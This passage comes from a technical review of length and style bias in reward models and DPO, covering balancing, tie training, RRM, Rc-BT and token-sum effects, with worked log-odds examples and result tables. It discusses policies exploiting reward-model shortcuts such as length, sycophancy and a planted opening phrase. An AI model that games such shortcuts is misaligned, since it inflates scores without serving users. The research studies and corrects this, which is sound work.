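On WebGPT, balancing removed the preference for length and almost everything else the model had learned. Its accuracy of 52.6% on about 1,600 test pairs is only about two standard errors above guessing, and below the 55.7% achieved by always choosing the longer response. On Stack Exchange, the model reached 61.9%, compared with 59.6% for the same length rule, although its scores hardly depended on length. Singhal and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models can learn features independent of length.

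Part of the fall in accuracy probably comes from the test. The researchers used the same test sets throughout, so longer responses presumably still won more than half of the test pairs, which puts a model without a length preference at a disadvantage.

Training on less data could also lower accuracy, and Singhal and colleagues don't report a control trained on a random subset of the same size. (The "random baseline" in their results is the 50% that guessing would achieve.) The closest substitute is a third set of reward models, trained on about half of each dataset, which reached 58.8% on WebGPT, 59.5% on Stack Exchange and 77.2% on RLCD. Since half of the WebGPT pairs were enough for 58.8%, a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the balanced model's 52.6%. On Stack Exchange, the model trained on half the data did worse than the balanced one, so the loss of data may have mattered there.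 This comparison is only weak evidence, because the researchers chose the halves by how confidently an earlier model had judged the pairs.

The RLCD result is the hardest to explain. Balancing discarded at least a quarter of the pairs, yet the correlation between score and length barely changed. One possible reason is that the researchers balanced the length of the training responses but measured the correlation on newly generated ones. RLCD's rejected responses come from a model instructed to be unhelpful, so the reward model may have learned to reward signs of engaging with the request. If longer generated answers contain more of these signs, they will score higher even if the model doesn't reward length itself.

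Reward models based on the larger Llama-2 13B were only slightly more accurate. A reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness labels had a length correlation of about −0.3, and PPO with this model did not lengthen the answers. Singhal and colleagues point out that a short response, such as a refusal, is often harmless. Whether a reward model prefers longer or shorter answers therefore depends on what the labels reward.

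### Confident predictions follow length

To find out why a modest imbalance has such a large effect, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on the full data for five passes and recorded the reward margin of every training pair after each pass except the first. They averaged each pair's margins, grouped pairs with similar averages and computed the length-heuristic accuracy of each group.

Most pairs had a margin near zero, so the model had learned little about them. Among the others, the higher a group's average margin, the more often the chosen response was the longer one. Where the margin was strongly negative, the model had usually preferred the longer response confidently, although the shorter one was labelled as better. This pattern was strongest on WebGPT, the dataset with the smallest overall imbalance.

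This is consistent with the researchers' suspicion that a few easy pairs have an outsized influence. But the pattern would be much the same if the model had learned its length bonus equally from all the pairs, because any length bonus raises the margin when the chosen response is longer and lowers it when it is shorter.

The reward models trained on half the data are a more direct test, because their training sets contained only low-confidence pairs. Without the easy pairs, the length correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT, from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack Exchange and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. Easy pairs therefore seem to contribute to the preference for length, but on WebGPT at least, the model could still learn most of it from the remaining pairs.

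### What happened to the policies

Singhal and colleagues then used the balanced reward models to train policies with PPO. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, compared these policies' answers to 500 held-out prompts per dataset with those of a policy trained on the standard reward model.

| Policy | Stack Exchange: tokens | Stack Exchange: preferred to standard | RLCD: tokens | RLCD: preferred to standard |
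|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 203 | 42% | 59 | 37% |
| Standard reward model | 257 | 50% | 94 | 50% |
| Balanced reward model | 148 | 57% | 82 | 44% |

On Stack Exchange, the policy trained with balanced data wrote shorter answers than the starting model, and the annotators preferred them to the standard policy's. On RLCD, the policy still lengthened its answers, though by less than the standard one, and it lost more comparisons than it won. The paper leaves the policy result for balanced WebGPT data blank. It does the same elsewhere for runs in which the reward failed to rise. That failure would be unsurprising here, since the reward model's accuracy was close to chance.

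The Stack Exchange result may be weaker evidence about length than it seems. The researchers cut generated answers off at 256 tokens, and the standard policy's answers averaged 257 by their count, so nearly all of them must have reached the limit. Two of the paper's three sample answers from after PPO stop mid-sentence. The annotators may have preferred the balanced policy's answers partly because they were complete. But truncation doesn't explain every gain over the standard policy. A policy whose reward model was trained with additional, randomly re-paired responses gave answers just as long and still won 58% of comparisons.

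Singhal and colleagues also tried to control length during reinforcement learning, without changing the preference data. They tripled the penalty for moving away from the reference model, left overlong answers out of the updates, subtracted points for length and rescaled the scores. On WebGPT, three of these measures cut the average answer from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. In several runs the reward never rose. In every successful run, the answers were still longer than the starting model's, and the annotators preferred the resulting policies to the standard one only 41 to 49% of the time.

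Changing the data was thus the only intervention that produced a better policy than standard PPO, and it did so on only one dataset. DPO, which uses no separate reward model, also lengthened outputs when trained on the unbalanced data. The average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

### Why balancing can overcorrect

Mirror matching assumes that length should not predict the winner. Suppose annotators care only about quality, and the longer answer wins 60% of pairs because it is more often better. Between two equally good answers, the longer one would win half the time, so an accurate reward model would give no bonus for length.

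Balancing these data discards a third of the pairs that the longer answer won and none of those that it lost. It does this regardless of quality, so it also affects pairs in which both answers are equally good. If there are 600 such pairs, the longer answer wins 300 of them before balancing and 200 of the remaining 500, or 40%, afterwards. A reward model that fits the remaining labels must therefore learn to penalize length.

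The size of the penalty follows from the odds. Keeping only a fraction (1 − p)/p of the longer answer's wins multiplies its odds of winning by that fraction, whatever the difference in quality. In logarithms,

log-odds after balancing = log-odds before balancing − ln(p/(1 − p))

When p is 0.6, balancing subtracts 0.41 from the log-odds that the longer answer is preferred. Those log-odds were zero for equally good answers, so the balanced model learns a penalty of 0.41 for the longer one. If length were the only difference between the answers, a model would learn a bonus of the same size from a 60% majority for the longer answer.

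Each bin has its own penalty. If the longer answer wins 55% of pairs with a small difference in length and 70% of pairs with a large one, balancing subtracts 0.20 from the longer answer's log-odds of winning in the first group and 0.85 in the second. The model then learns to penalize longer answers more. The policy can amplify this penalty just as it amplifies a bonus.

Balancing can also remove too little. Suppose annotators do reward length for its own sake, but quality matters more. In half of the pairs, the longer answer is better, and quality adds 2 to its log-odds of winning. In the other half, it is worse, and quality subtracts 2. Because quality decides most pairs, the longer answer needs a length bonus of 0.91 to win 60% of all pairs. Balancing still subtracts only 0.41, which leaves a bonus of 0.50.

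The same 60% majority can therefore lead to three different results.

| Why the longer answer wins 60% | Wins between equally good answers, before balancing | Wins after balancing | What the balanced model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is more often the better one | 50% | 40% | A penalty of 0.41 |
| Annotators reward length, and nothing else matters | 60% | 50% | No preference |
| Annotators reward length, but quality decides most pairs | 71% | 62% | A bonus of 0.50 |

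The results of Singhal and colleagues are compatible with both kinds of error. After balancing, length correlations were slightly negative on WebGPT and Stack Exchange, and the Stack Exchange policy gave answers 27% shorter than the starting model's. A small learned penalty on length would explain this. Much of the preference for length survived on RLCD, where the reward models were most accurate and features other than length must therefore have been most informative. These are only possible explanations, since the study did not measure how often longer answers win at equal quality.

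A developer would need that number to choose the right correction. It cannot be worked out from the longer responses' share of wins in the whole dataset, because that share is 60% in all three cases. The developer could estimate it using an independent measure of quality, such as correctness checks on mathematics problems. If the longer of two correct solutions wins 55% of the time, the developer can aim to remove that preference and leave the longer solutions' other wins alone.

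### Sampling with a temperature

The experiments of Singhal and colleagues are now a historical starting point, because they used Llama-7B, which is far weaker than current models, and developers have since adopted other ways to control length. But length bias has persisted. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and score of about 0.27 to 0.47 for several reward models, including models trained to have no length bias.

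Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, used a softer form of subsampling. They worked with datasets in which each label reflects a single criterion, such as honesty or helpfulness. They used small reward models to estimate, one criterion at a time, which response the other criteria would favour. They then trained a policy with DPO on the pairs where the criteria agreed most. A length preference in the reward models would have distorted this selection, so the researchers tried to prevent it when training the models.

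Their method uses only two buckets. One holds the pairs whose chosen response is at least as long as the rejected one, and the other holds the rest. If these buckets make up shares f₁ and f₂ of the data, the first supplies the following share of the training sample:

exp(f₁/τ) / (exp(f₁/τ) + exp(f₂/τ))

The temperature τ sets the strength of the correction. If the longer response won 65% of the pairs in a dataset, the formula gives these shares.

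| Temperature τ | Longer winners in the sample |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77% |
| 0.48 | 65% |
| 1 | 57% |
| 3 | 52% |

A temperature of 1 therefore removes about half of the imbalance, and higher values bring the sample closer to an even split. A temperature of about 0.48 leaves the imbalance unchanged, and lower values increase it. This threshold depends on the dataset but never exceeds 0.5, so any temperature above 0.5 reduces an imbalance.

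A partial correction is a compromise between the errors described above. Sampling at a temperature of 1 lowers the log-odds that the longer response wins from 0.62 to 0.30. If longer responses had won only on merit, the reward model would learn a length penalty of 0.32, about half the penalty from full balancing. It would keep a length bonus of 0.30 if they had won only because annotators like length. Keeping a mixture of both kinds of pair can also help in itself. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) compared DPO on a long and a short subset of UltraFeedback with DPO on both together, and the combined data gave the best average score.

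Zhang and colleagues did not have to discard any extra pairs to make the correction. They were already training the small reward models on only 30% of the pairs, and even the smaller bucket in the example contains more than enough pairs for its share of a sample that size.

However, two buckets are much coarser than bins of 10 tokens. If the longer winners typically exceed their rivals by 300 tokens and the shorter winners fall short by only 20, an even split still rewards a model for raising the score with each extra token. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by adding a length penalty. During training, they subtracted a small amount from each reward margin for every token by which the chosen response was longer, and they subtracted the same amount again when they used the scores.

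As the paper states it, this penalty should cancel in a fully trained model. The model can fit the labels by adding to its score exactly what the penalty subtracts. The second subtraction then removes that addition, so the final scores would match those of an ordinary reward model. Any benefit must therefore come from incomplete training, because training starts with a slight penalty on length and may stop before the model has undone it.

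The penalty nevertheless seemed to help. On UltraFeedback, with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with GPT-4's) rose from 11.70% without the penalty to 13.81% with the best setting. It fell back to 11.85% when the penalty was 100 times stronger. On HelpSteer, the win rate rose less, from 6.91% to 7.67%. These win rates are not statistically corrected for length, so they do not show how much of the gains came from better answers rather than from changes in length.

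The value of the sampling is less clear. In one ablation, Zhang and colleagues removed both the sampling and the penalty, and performance fell. The combination therefore helped, but the penalty could account for the whole effect. A separate test would keep the penalty fixed and compare sampling at several temperatures with ordinary random sampling.

Unlike the 2023 study, this study compares the selected data with a random subset of equal size. Llama3.1-8B had a win rate of 21.00% when trained on the selected 30% of UltraFeedback, compared with 14.72% for a random 30% and 15.18% for the full dataset. Having less data therefore doesn't explain the gain. This comparison supports the selection method as a whole, and length balancing is only a small part of that method.

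### Limiting the length gap in Olmo 3

Discarding pairs until longer and shorter responses win equally often removes much of the data when one model writes the chosen responses and a weaker model writes the rejected ones. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that when Qwen3-4B wrote the chosen responses and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, the chosen response was longer in 81.66% of pairs, with a median difference of 510 characters. In a preference mixture for a small OLMo 2 model, the chosen response was longer in only 55.25% of pairs.

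If no pair has two responses of equal length, mirror matching would discard at least 63% of the Qwen pairs but only about 10.5% of the OLMo pairs. In the Qwen data, it would also subtract 1.49 from the log-odds of the longer response being preferred, more than three times as much as in the 60% example. Much of that reduction could be overcorrection, since the larger model probably writes better answers as well as longer ones.

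*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach to data of this kind. Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data along with the models. The preference data for the Instruct version, which answers without a visible chain of reasoning, has about 260,000 pairs. In some, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. In others, GPT-4.1 judged four responses from different models, and the developers paired the best with the worst.

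Both sources favoured long responses. In a fifth of the judged pairs, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. In a fifth of the pairs from a large and a small model, it was at least 564 tokens longer. Ettinger and colleagues attribute this to judges that prefer longer answers and to larger models that write more.

In response, they discarded pairs from the chat and multi-turn parts of the data if the two responses differed by more than 100 tokens. They did not cap the difference in other parts, such as mathematics and code, because they had found that longer responses help with reasoning tasks.

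Unlike mirror matching, a cap discards pairs with a large length difference whichever response won, so it doesn't correct the imbalance among the pairs it keeps. If the longer response wins 80% of the pairs that differ by less than 100 tokens, it will still win 80% of the pairs left after a 100-token cap. The cap could even strengthen the preference for length per token. A 60% majority at a typical difference of 500 tokens implies a bonus of about 0.0008 per token, while the same majority at 50 tokens implies 0.008. A cap therefore works best if most of the imbalance is in the pairs with large differences.

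A cap that ignores the label also avoids some of the overcorrection. Mirror matching removes wins of the longer response because they are wins, which shifts the odds against length. The cap doesn't shift the odds among the pairs it keeps. But it may discard many of the most informative pairs, since responses from a strong and a weak model tend to differ in length as well as quality. Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO benefits from a large difference in quality between the two responses.

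The developers tried several cutoffs, each producing its own dataset. For each cutoff, they varied the learning rate and the number of pairs, and kept the best-performing checkpoint (a saved version of the model). To decide how strict the filter should be, they compared these checkpoints' performance with their answer length and ran "vibe tests", their term for reading and judging answers informally.

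According to Ettinger and colleagues, length control made the answers substantially shorter but lowered scores on benchmarks that reward long solutions, especially the mathematics tests AIME and MATH. In the informal tests, the team almost always preferred the shorter, more direct model, and it chose usability over the higher scores. Because the team wanted concise answers, its judgements are weaker evidence than a blind comparison by outside users would be.

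A filter that shrinks a dataset can raise some scores and lower others even if balance has no effect. In a separate experiment with pairs from a large and a small model, scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles improved up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell, while AIME scores kept rising for longer. The developers reduced this problem by varying the number of pairs for each cutoff. An equal-sized random subset would have addressed it in the 2023 experiments. The developers also used a version of DPO that divides by response length, so the filter was not their only protection against long answers.

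The length-controlled model scored lower only at first. After a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks that included mathematics and code, it performed better than the model without length control. Its training was also steadier, while the other model showed signs of instability earlier. The developers suggest that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens available per response when they trained the 7-billion-parameter model, but they did not test this separately.

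For the final Instruct model, they applied reinforcement learning to two DPO checkpoints, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but did better in the informal tests. They ranked the results by average score and broke ties using benchmarks on which longer answers do not help. Answer length and another round of informal tests also influenced the choice. During this stage, the published 7-billion-parameter model rose from 79.6% to 87.3% on MATH and from 23.5% to 44.3% on AIME 2024, while its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 43.3% to 40.9%. These changes reflect the whole stage, so they don't measure how much the length filter contributed.

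## Balancing by adding or rewriting pairs

Subsampling can only use comparisons already in the dataset. If the longer response won every pair with a gap of more than 300 tokens, matching would discard all of them, and the model would learn nothing about such gaps. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because the new pairs will have the same imbalance. Developers can instead construct pairs that correct it. If the longer response won 600 of 1,000 pairs, adding 200 pairs that the shorter response wins evens the count without discarding anything.

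Added pairs can also avoid the overcorrection that matching can cause, because developers can control how the two responses differ in quality. For instance, an answer and a padded copy of it differ in little besides length. The reward model learns to penalize padding if the padded copy always loses, and to ignore padding if each version wins half the time.

### Borrowing responses from other prompts

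Robust reward model training, or RRM, adds preference pairs without any new text. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) starts from a causal diagram with two possible causes of a preference label, how well each response answers the prompt and artifacts. An artifact is the paper's term for a property of the responses that does not depend on the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. Ordinary data can't separate the two causes if, for example, the better answer is always the longer one.

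For many responses, a reward model's score seems to depend little on the prompt. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained six reward models on human preferences and replaced every test prompt with the words "empty prompt". Accuracy rose slightly for five of the six. With random prompts from other examples, accuracy stayed within about five points of the original. In both tests, the models chose the same response as they had with the original prompt in at least 85% of pairs. The longer response was the preferred one in 59.8% of the test pairs, so a preference for length could explain much of this.

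RRM mixes responses from different examples so that choosing between them depends on the prompt. Liu and colleagues shuffle the dataset twice to match each example with two others at random. A prompt about baking bread keeps its own two responses and gains four more, perhaps two about tax and two about football. These six responses form 15 pairs.

| Responses in the pair | Label | Pairs per prompt |
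|---|---|---|
| Both belong to the prompt | As in the original data | 1 |
| One belongs to the prompt | That response wins | 8 |
| Neither belongs to the prompt | Tie | 6 |

The rejected answer about bread therefore beats the chosen answer about tax. This assumes that a rejected answer is still an acceptable reply to its own prompt.

In the eight pairs with one borrowed response, the winner depends on the prompt. Each response wins four such comparisons under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts, regardless of its length or formatting. A model that ignored the prompt could do no better than guess on these pairs. If a single length bonus applied to all 15 pairs, a 60% majority for longer responses in the original pairs would shrink to 50.7% over the whole set, and the best-fitting bonus would fall from 0.41 to 0.03.

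The original pairs keep their imbalance, so a flexible model could still reward length only when both responses are on topic. Liu and colleagues argue that the added pairs remove the artifact's influence on the label, but their proof relies on those pairs and does not rule out such a model.

Most added pairs are too easy to teach a reward model much, because an off-topic answer is easy to spot, such as one about tax in reply to a question about bread. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model first and ran it on a random half of the added pairs. They kept only those for which its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. This left about 1.7 million pairs, roughly a third of those tested, which they added to the 700,000 original pairs from the RLHFlow mixture.

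The chosen response was longer in about 60% of the original pairs. In the combined data, each range of lengths had nearly equal numbers of chosen and rejected responses, and the chosen ones were shorter on average. The filter may have contributed, because a model that favours length makes most of its mistakes when a short relevant answer is paired with a long irrelevant one, so the filter would keep many such pairs.

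### What RRM improved

The main reward models started from Google's Gemma-2-9b-it. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, RRM raised average accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% in the Chat Hard category and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety. But it fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning, which covers mathematics and code. A smaller model also lost about two points on reasoning.

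Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code. This could explain why performance did not improve there, but not why it fell. It may have fallen because the added pairs, about 70% of the data, mostly train the model to recognise relevance, which does not help it choose between two relevant solutions when one contains an error.

To test the effect on policies, the researchers had Gemma-2-9b-it write five answers to each prompt. Each reward model picked the best and worst of the five, and the researchers used DPO to train a policy on each model's pairs. The table also includes ODIN, a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality. MT-Bench gives answers in two-turn conversations a score out of 10.

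| Reward model | MT-Bench | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.27 | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 8.39 | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 8.31 | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 8.44 | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

RRM raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 19 points but the raw win rate by only 2. Most of the length-controlled gain therefore comes from doing about as well with answers 29% shorter. The ties added less than a point to either win rate, and the version without them had the best MT-Bench score, so the borrowed responses labelled as losers must account for most of the effect. RRM trained on more than three times as many pairs as the ordinary model, and the experiment did not control for the extra training.

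Liu and colleagues also planted an artifact to test whether RRM would remove it. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses and retrained both reward models. They then added the phrase to some of the candidate answers and used each model to select the best of 8 or 64. RRM selected answers with the phrase less often than the other model did, although its procedure did not single out that phrase. A second test with an emoji gave the same result.

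### Choosing which ties to add

RRM's ties compare two answers that are both irrelevant to the prompt. A later method, tie training, compares two answers to the same prompt that are equally good but differ in a feature that doesn't affect quality. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of ties that tie training needs. They point out that RRM keeps many added pairs even after filtering, which increases the compute needed for training.

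To make a tie, they alter an irrelevant feature of a chosen response while trying to preserve its content. Either version is equally likely to be the winner. If the model scores one version higher by a margin m, the average loss over the two possible labels is

loss(m) = −½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The loss on a tied pair is lowest when the margin m between the two scores is zero, so training pulls the scores together. The strength of the pull is proportional to tanh(m/2), which is 0.10 for a margin of 0.2 and 0.76 for a margin of 2. A tied pair has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally.

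Moya and colleagues therefore select the ties with the largest margins, in either direction. They prove that, among methods that use only the margins, this gives the largest expected reduction in reliance on irrelevant features. The proof covers small changes to a simplified model and assumes that the differences within ties follow a Gaussian distribution matched to the training data. In their experiments, which included language models, their selection methods reduced this reliance about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties. RRM's filter already applies a rough version of this rule by dropping ties when the first reward model gives each response a 30 to 70% chance of winning.

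### Making an attribute lose

After their diagnosis of five attributes, Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair the reward models. They looked for pairs in the Skywork data in which neither response showed the target attribute, then had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it. The original chosen response remained the winner. In a jargon pair, for example, an answer in plain language beats one full of technical terms. The paper counts the longer response as having the length attribute, so it is unclear how a pair whose responses differ in length could qualify.

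The additions were small compared with RRM's. The researchers added 1,000 pairs each for length and vagueness, 750 each for structure and jargon, and 500 for sycophancy. The structure and jargon sets also included 250 examples each from Chatbot Arena, to keep the training data from becoming too unusual. The researchers trained the four existing reward models further on each set separately.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The table shows the change for each attribute, in percentage points.

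| Attribute | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Vagueness and jargon account for the whole improvement in miscalibration. Across the other three attributes, miscalibration rose by an average of 1.7 points, though none of those three changes is clearly different from zero. The intervals around the changes are probably too wide, because they were calculated as if the results before and after training came from separate samples rather than the same pairs.

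The repair lowered the length skew from 60.1% to about 45%, closer to the human figure of 33.7%. But it hardly improved agreement with people. Assuming every changed verdict switched to the shorter version, about nine in every 100 verdicts moved towards the human majority, while six moved away.

For structure and sycophancy, the models' skew was already no higher than people's before the repair. In every new pair, the response with the attribute was the rejected one, so training pushed both skews further down. Bharadwaj and colleagues also explain the higher miscalibration as overcorrection. Comparing the models with people before choosing what to repair would have ruled out repairing either attribute.

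A combined repair used 500 new pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. It brought the skew to 45.2% for length, just over 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness, and reduced miscalibration by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points respectively. It also lowered RewardBench scores by about 0.9% on average, while the separate repairs left them essentially unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that RewardBench is only a coarse measure of how useful a reward model is in later training.

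### Teaching the model when length matters

Length should affect the score when the user asks for a particular length. Cai and colleagues found that their ordinary reward models favoured long answers but could not apply a length limit. When only one of two responses kept to the limit, the models picked it about half the time.

The obvious remedy is to add a length limit to the prompt and label the response that meets it as preferred. Models trained on this data quickly learned to follow length limits but became worse at judging quality. Cai and colleagues instead keep the response fixed and change the prompt, a method they call the response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model (Rc-BT).

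Suppose the chosen response has 200 words and the rejected one has 120. The chosen response should score higher under the original prompt than under the same prompt with "150 words or less" added, because it breaks that limit. The rejected response should score higher with the limit than without it, because it keeps to the limit. The loss for these two comparisons is

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x₁, chosen)) − λ log σ(r(x₂, rejected) − r(x, rejected))

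Here x is the original prompt, x₁ adds a length limit that the chosen response breaks, x₂ adds one that the rejected response meets, and λ weights the second comparison. The method also uses minimum lengths.

In these comparisons, any part of the reward that depends only on the response cancels, including a fixed bonus for its length, whereas in an ordinary pair the part that depends only on the prompt cancels. The model therefore has to relate the length to the instruction.

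Training needs both comparisons. A model trained on only the first can learn that any length limit lowers the score, and a model trained on only the second can learn that any limit raises it. When Cai and colleagues trained models on the first kind alone, the models lowered their scores for responses that kept to a limit. With either kind alone, accuracy on quality fell almost to that of an ordinary reward model, and accuracy on length instructions was again close to 50%. These drops suggest that extra training data alone does not explain the full method's gains.

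It is less clear why the method reduces the preference for length when the prompt contains no limit. The original pairs remain in the training data, and longer responses are still preferred more often in those pairs. Cai and colleagues hypothesize that if a model learns to detect length explicitly, it will rely on length less where it does not matter.

Their results fit this hypothesis. For the quality test, GPT-4o rewrote each test pair twice, once with a longer chosen response and once with a longer rejected response, so that length alone could not predict which response was chosen. Ordinary reward models based on six language models scored 54 to 61%. ODIN scored 56 to 68%, and Rc-BT scored 70 to 73%. The test depends on GPT-4o preserving the difference in quality when it changes the length.

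Policies trained with PPO on the Rc-BT reward models also wrote much shorter answers. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the average length fell from 597 to 277, and the share of comparisons won against the starting model rose from 40.3% to 49.3%. Compared with ordinary DPO, a DPO version of the method raised this share from 42.5% to 64.3% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 28.4% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

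### Reversing pairs that differ only in style

Changing the labels of existing pairs can also offset a difference in style. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) does this for models that learn new facts from documents. After a model has trained on the documents, its answer to a question is paired with a reference answer, which is always preferred.

Many of these losing answers are correct. In one dataset, a judge model rated about two thirds of them as consistent with the facts, and in another it rated 85% that way. Standard DPO lowers the probability of these answers anyway, so the model can learn to avoid facts it has just acquired.

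Yamamoto and Kawahara keep the label if the model's answer is wrong and reverse it if the answer is right. They weight the reversed pairs by p/(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs with a wrong answer. If two of five pairs contain a wrong answer, each of the other three gets a weight of 2/3. The two ordinary pairs push the model toward the reference style with a total weight of 2, and the three reversed pairs push it away with the same total weight, so only the factual difference should affect the training signal.

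Discarding the correct answers would leave the style difference in the remaining pairs. Tie training would label the style-only pairs at random, which doesn't push the model away from the reference style at the start of training. Exact cancellation requires the same style difference in every pair, which is plausible here because the reference answers share a template and one model writes all the others. The cancellation also holds only at the start of training, because the strength of each pair's signal changes as the model learns.

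On QuALITY, a test of questions about long stories, the model answered 56.2% correctly from memory after learning the texts. Style-debiased DPO raised this to 59.2% at its best checkpoint. Over three random seeds, its best checkpoints averaged 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. Removing the reversed pairs reduced its accuracy to 55.8%. Standard DPO lowered the model's accuracy to 52.8% with its original settings and left it about unchanged at lower learning rates.

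The difference was larger on AToKE, a set of questions about facts that change over time. The method raised overall accuracy from 88.5% to 98.2%, while standard DPO lowered it to 73.8%. Each result comes from a single seed, and a language model both judged the training answers and scored the test. The method is hard to apply to open-ended preferences, because two factually correct answers can differ in clarity or usefulness, and reversing the label could reward the worse one.

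### Rewriting errors and other costs

Adding pairs avoids losing data but has other drawbacks, which depend on whether the method changes the response text and whether the developer has to name the attribute in advance.

| Method | Response text used in the added or relabelled pairs | Attribute named in advance? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Existing responses | No | Bad responses can win or tie |
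| Selective tie learning | Altered chosen responses | Yes | Failed alterations count as ties |
| Repair by Bharadwaj and colleagues | Rewritten rejected responses | Yes | The model penalizes traces of rewriting |
| Rc-BT | Existing responses with new prompts | Yes, length | The instruction must be easy to check |
| Style-debiased DPO | Existing responses | No | The judge mistakes a factual error for a style difference |

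Rewriting can introduce a new shortcut. In the repair pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, GPT-4o rewrote only the losing response, so GPT-4o's typical phrasing also predicts the label. Both versions in the test pairs were rewrites, so a general dislike of rewritten text should not affect the measured gains. However, GPT-4o added attributes such as jargon to the training and test responses using largely the same instructions, so the reward models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's jargon better than jargon in ordinary answers.

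Ties avoid this shortcut because the altered version wins half the time. But if the alteration removes a necessary fact, the tie teaches the model that the fact does not matter. Selecting ties with large margins could make this worse, since a model may strongly prefer one version because the other is damaged. A developer could check the selected ties for lost content before training.

Methods that require a named attribute leave other shortcuts in place. RRM addresses many shortcuts at once, including unnoticed ones, but only those that don't depend on the prompt. It can't isolate sycophancy, because whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user wrote. Adding an irrelevant response from another conversation doesn't teach the model how to treat that agreement.

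RRM can also mislabel pairs that differ in a quality that matters under every prompt, such as safety. It can label an unsafe response as better than a harmless but irrelevant one, or label a safe and an unsafe response as tied. Liu and colleagues suggest filtering such pairs with a safety model or checking them against written rules, but leave both to future work. Safety accuracy still rose in their main experiment and stayed level in the smaller model.

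## Length effects that come from the loss and not from the data

Balancing can remove a length preference only if the labels cause it. A model trained with DPO can also learn one from the loss, because DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens and a longer response adds more terms. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several corrections. Some change how the loss adds up tokens, while others are meant to offset the length bias in the labels without discarding pairs.

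### How a sum over tokens favours length

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens. The implicit reward is therefore

implicit reward = β × Σ log[π(token) / π₀(token)]

where the sum runs over every token in the response. Suppose two equally good answers have 100 and 300 tokens, and training has given every token in both a log-ratio of 0.02, which makes it about 2% more likely than under the reference model. The table shows the rewards when β is 0.1.

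| Reward computed from | 100-token answer | 300-token answer | Advantage of the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the log-ratios | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Mean log-ratio × 200 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Under the implicit reward, the longer answer has a 60% chance of winning with the sum and a 50% chance with the mean. The factor of 200, the average length of the two answers, only keeps the rewards on their usual scale. Without it, both rewards would be 0.002, so developers who use the plain mean need a much larger β.

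The same advantage can arise from balanced labels. Suppose a clear answer beats a confusing one in every pair, and the longer answer wins half the time. Training might give clear text a log-ratio of 0.02 per token and leave confusing text at zero. In pairs of 100 and 300 tokens, the reward margin is then 0.6 when the clear answer is longer and 0.2 when it is shorter. The policy ranks every pair correctly, and further training raises both margins. No pair compares two clear answers, so nothing in the data corrects the 0.4 advantage of a 300-token clear answer over a 100-token one. If confusing text instead had a log-ratio of −0.02 per token, the shorter of two confusing answers would get the higher reward.

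In theory, a fully trained policy avoids this problem. Its total log-ratio depends on the reward and the prompt, not on the number of tokens, so each token of the 300-token answer would have a third of the log-ratio of a token in the shorter answer. But a network that has learned to favour a style token by token may never reach that solution.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), citing experiments from *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), reports that the implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on preference data like that used in training, but substantially on answers sampled from the trained policy. This pattern fits the account above. The expected log-ratio of each token a policy samples is never negative, so their sum over an answer tends to grow with the answer's length.

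A higher implicit reward for long answers doesn't necessarily make outputs longer. In the example, the 300-token answer became about 55 times as likely relative to the 100-token one, but any probability it gained could have come from other long answers. Average length rises only if probability shifts from short answers as a group to long ones.

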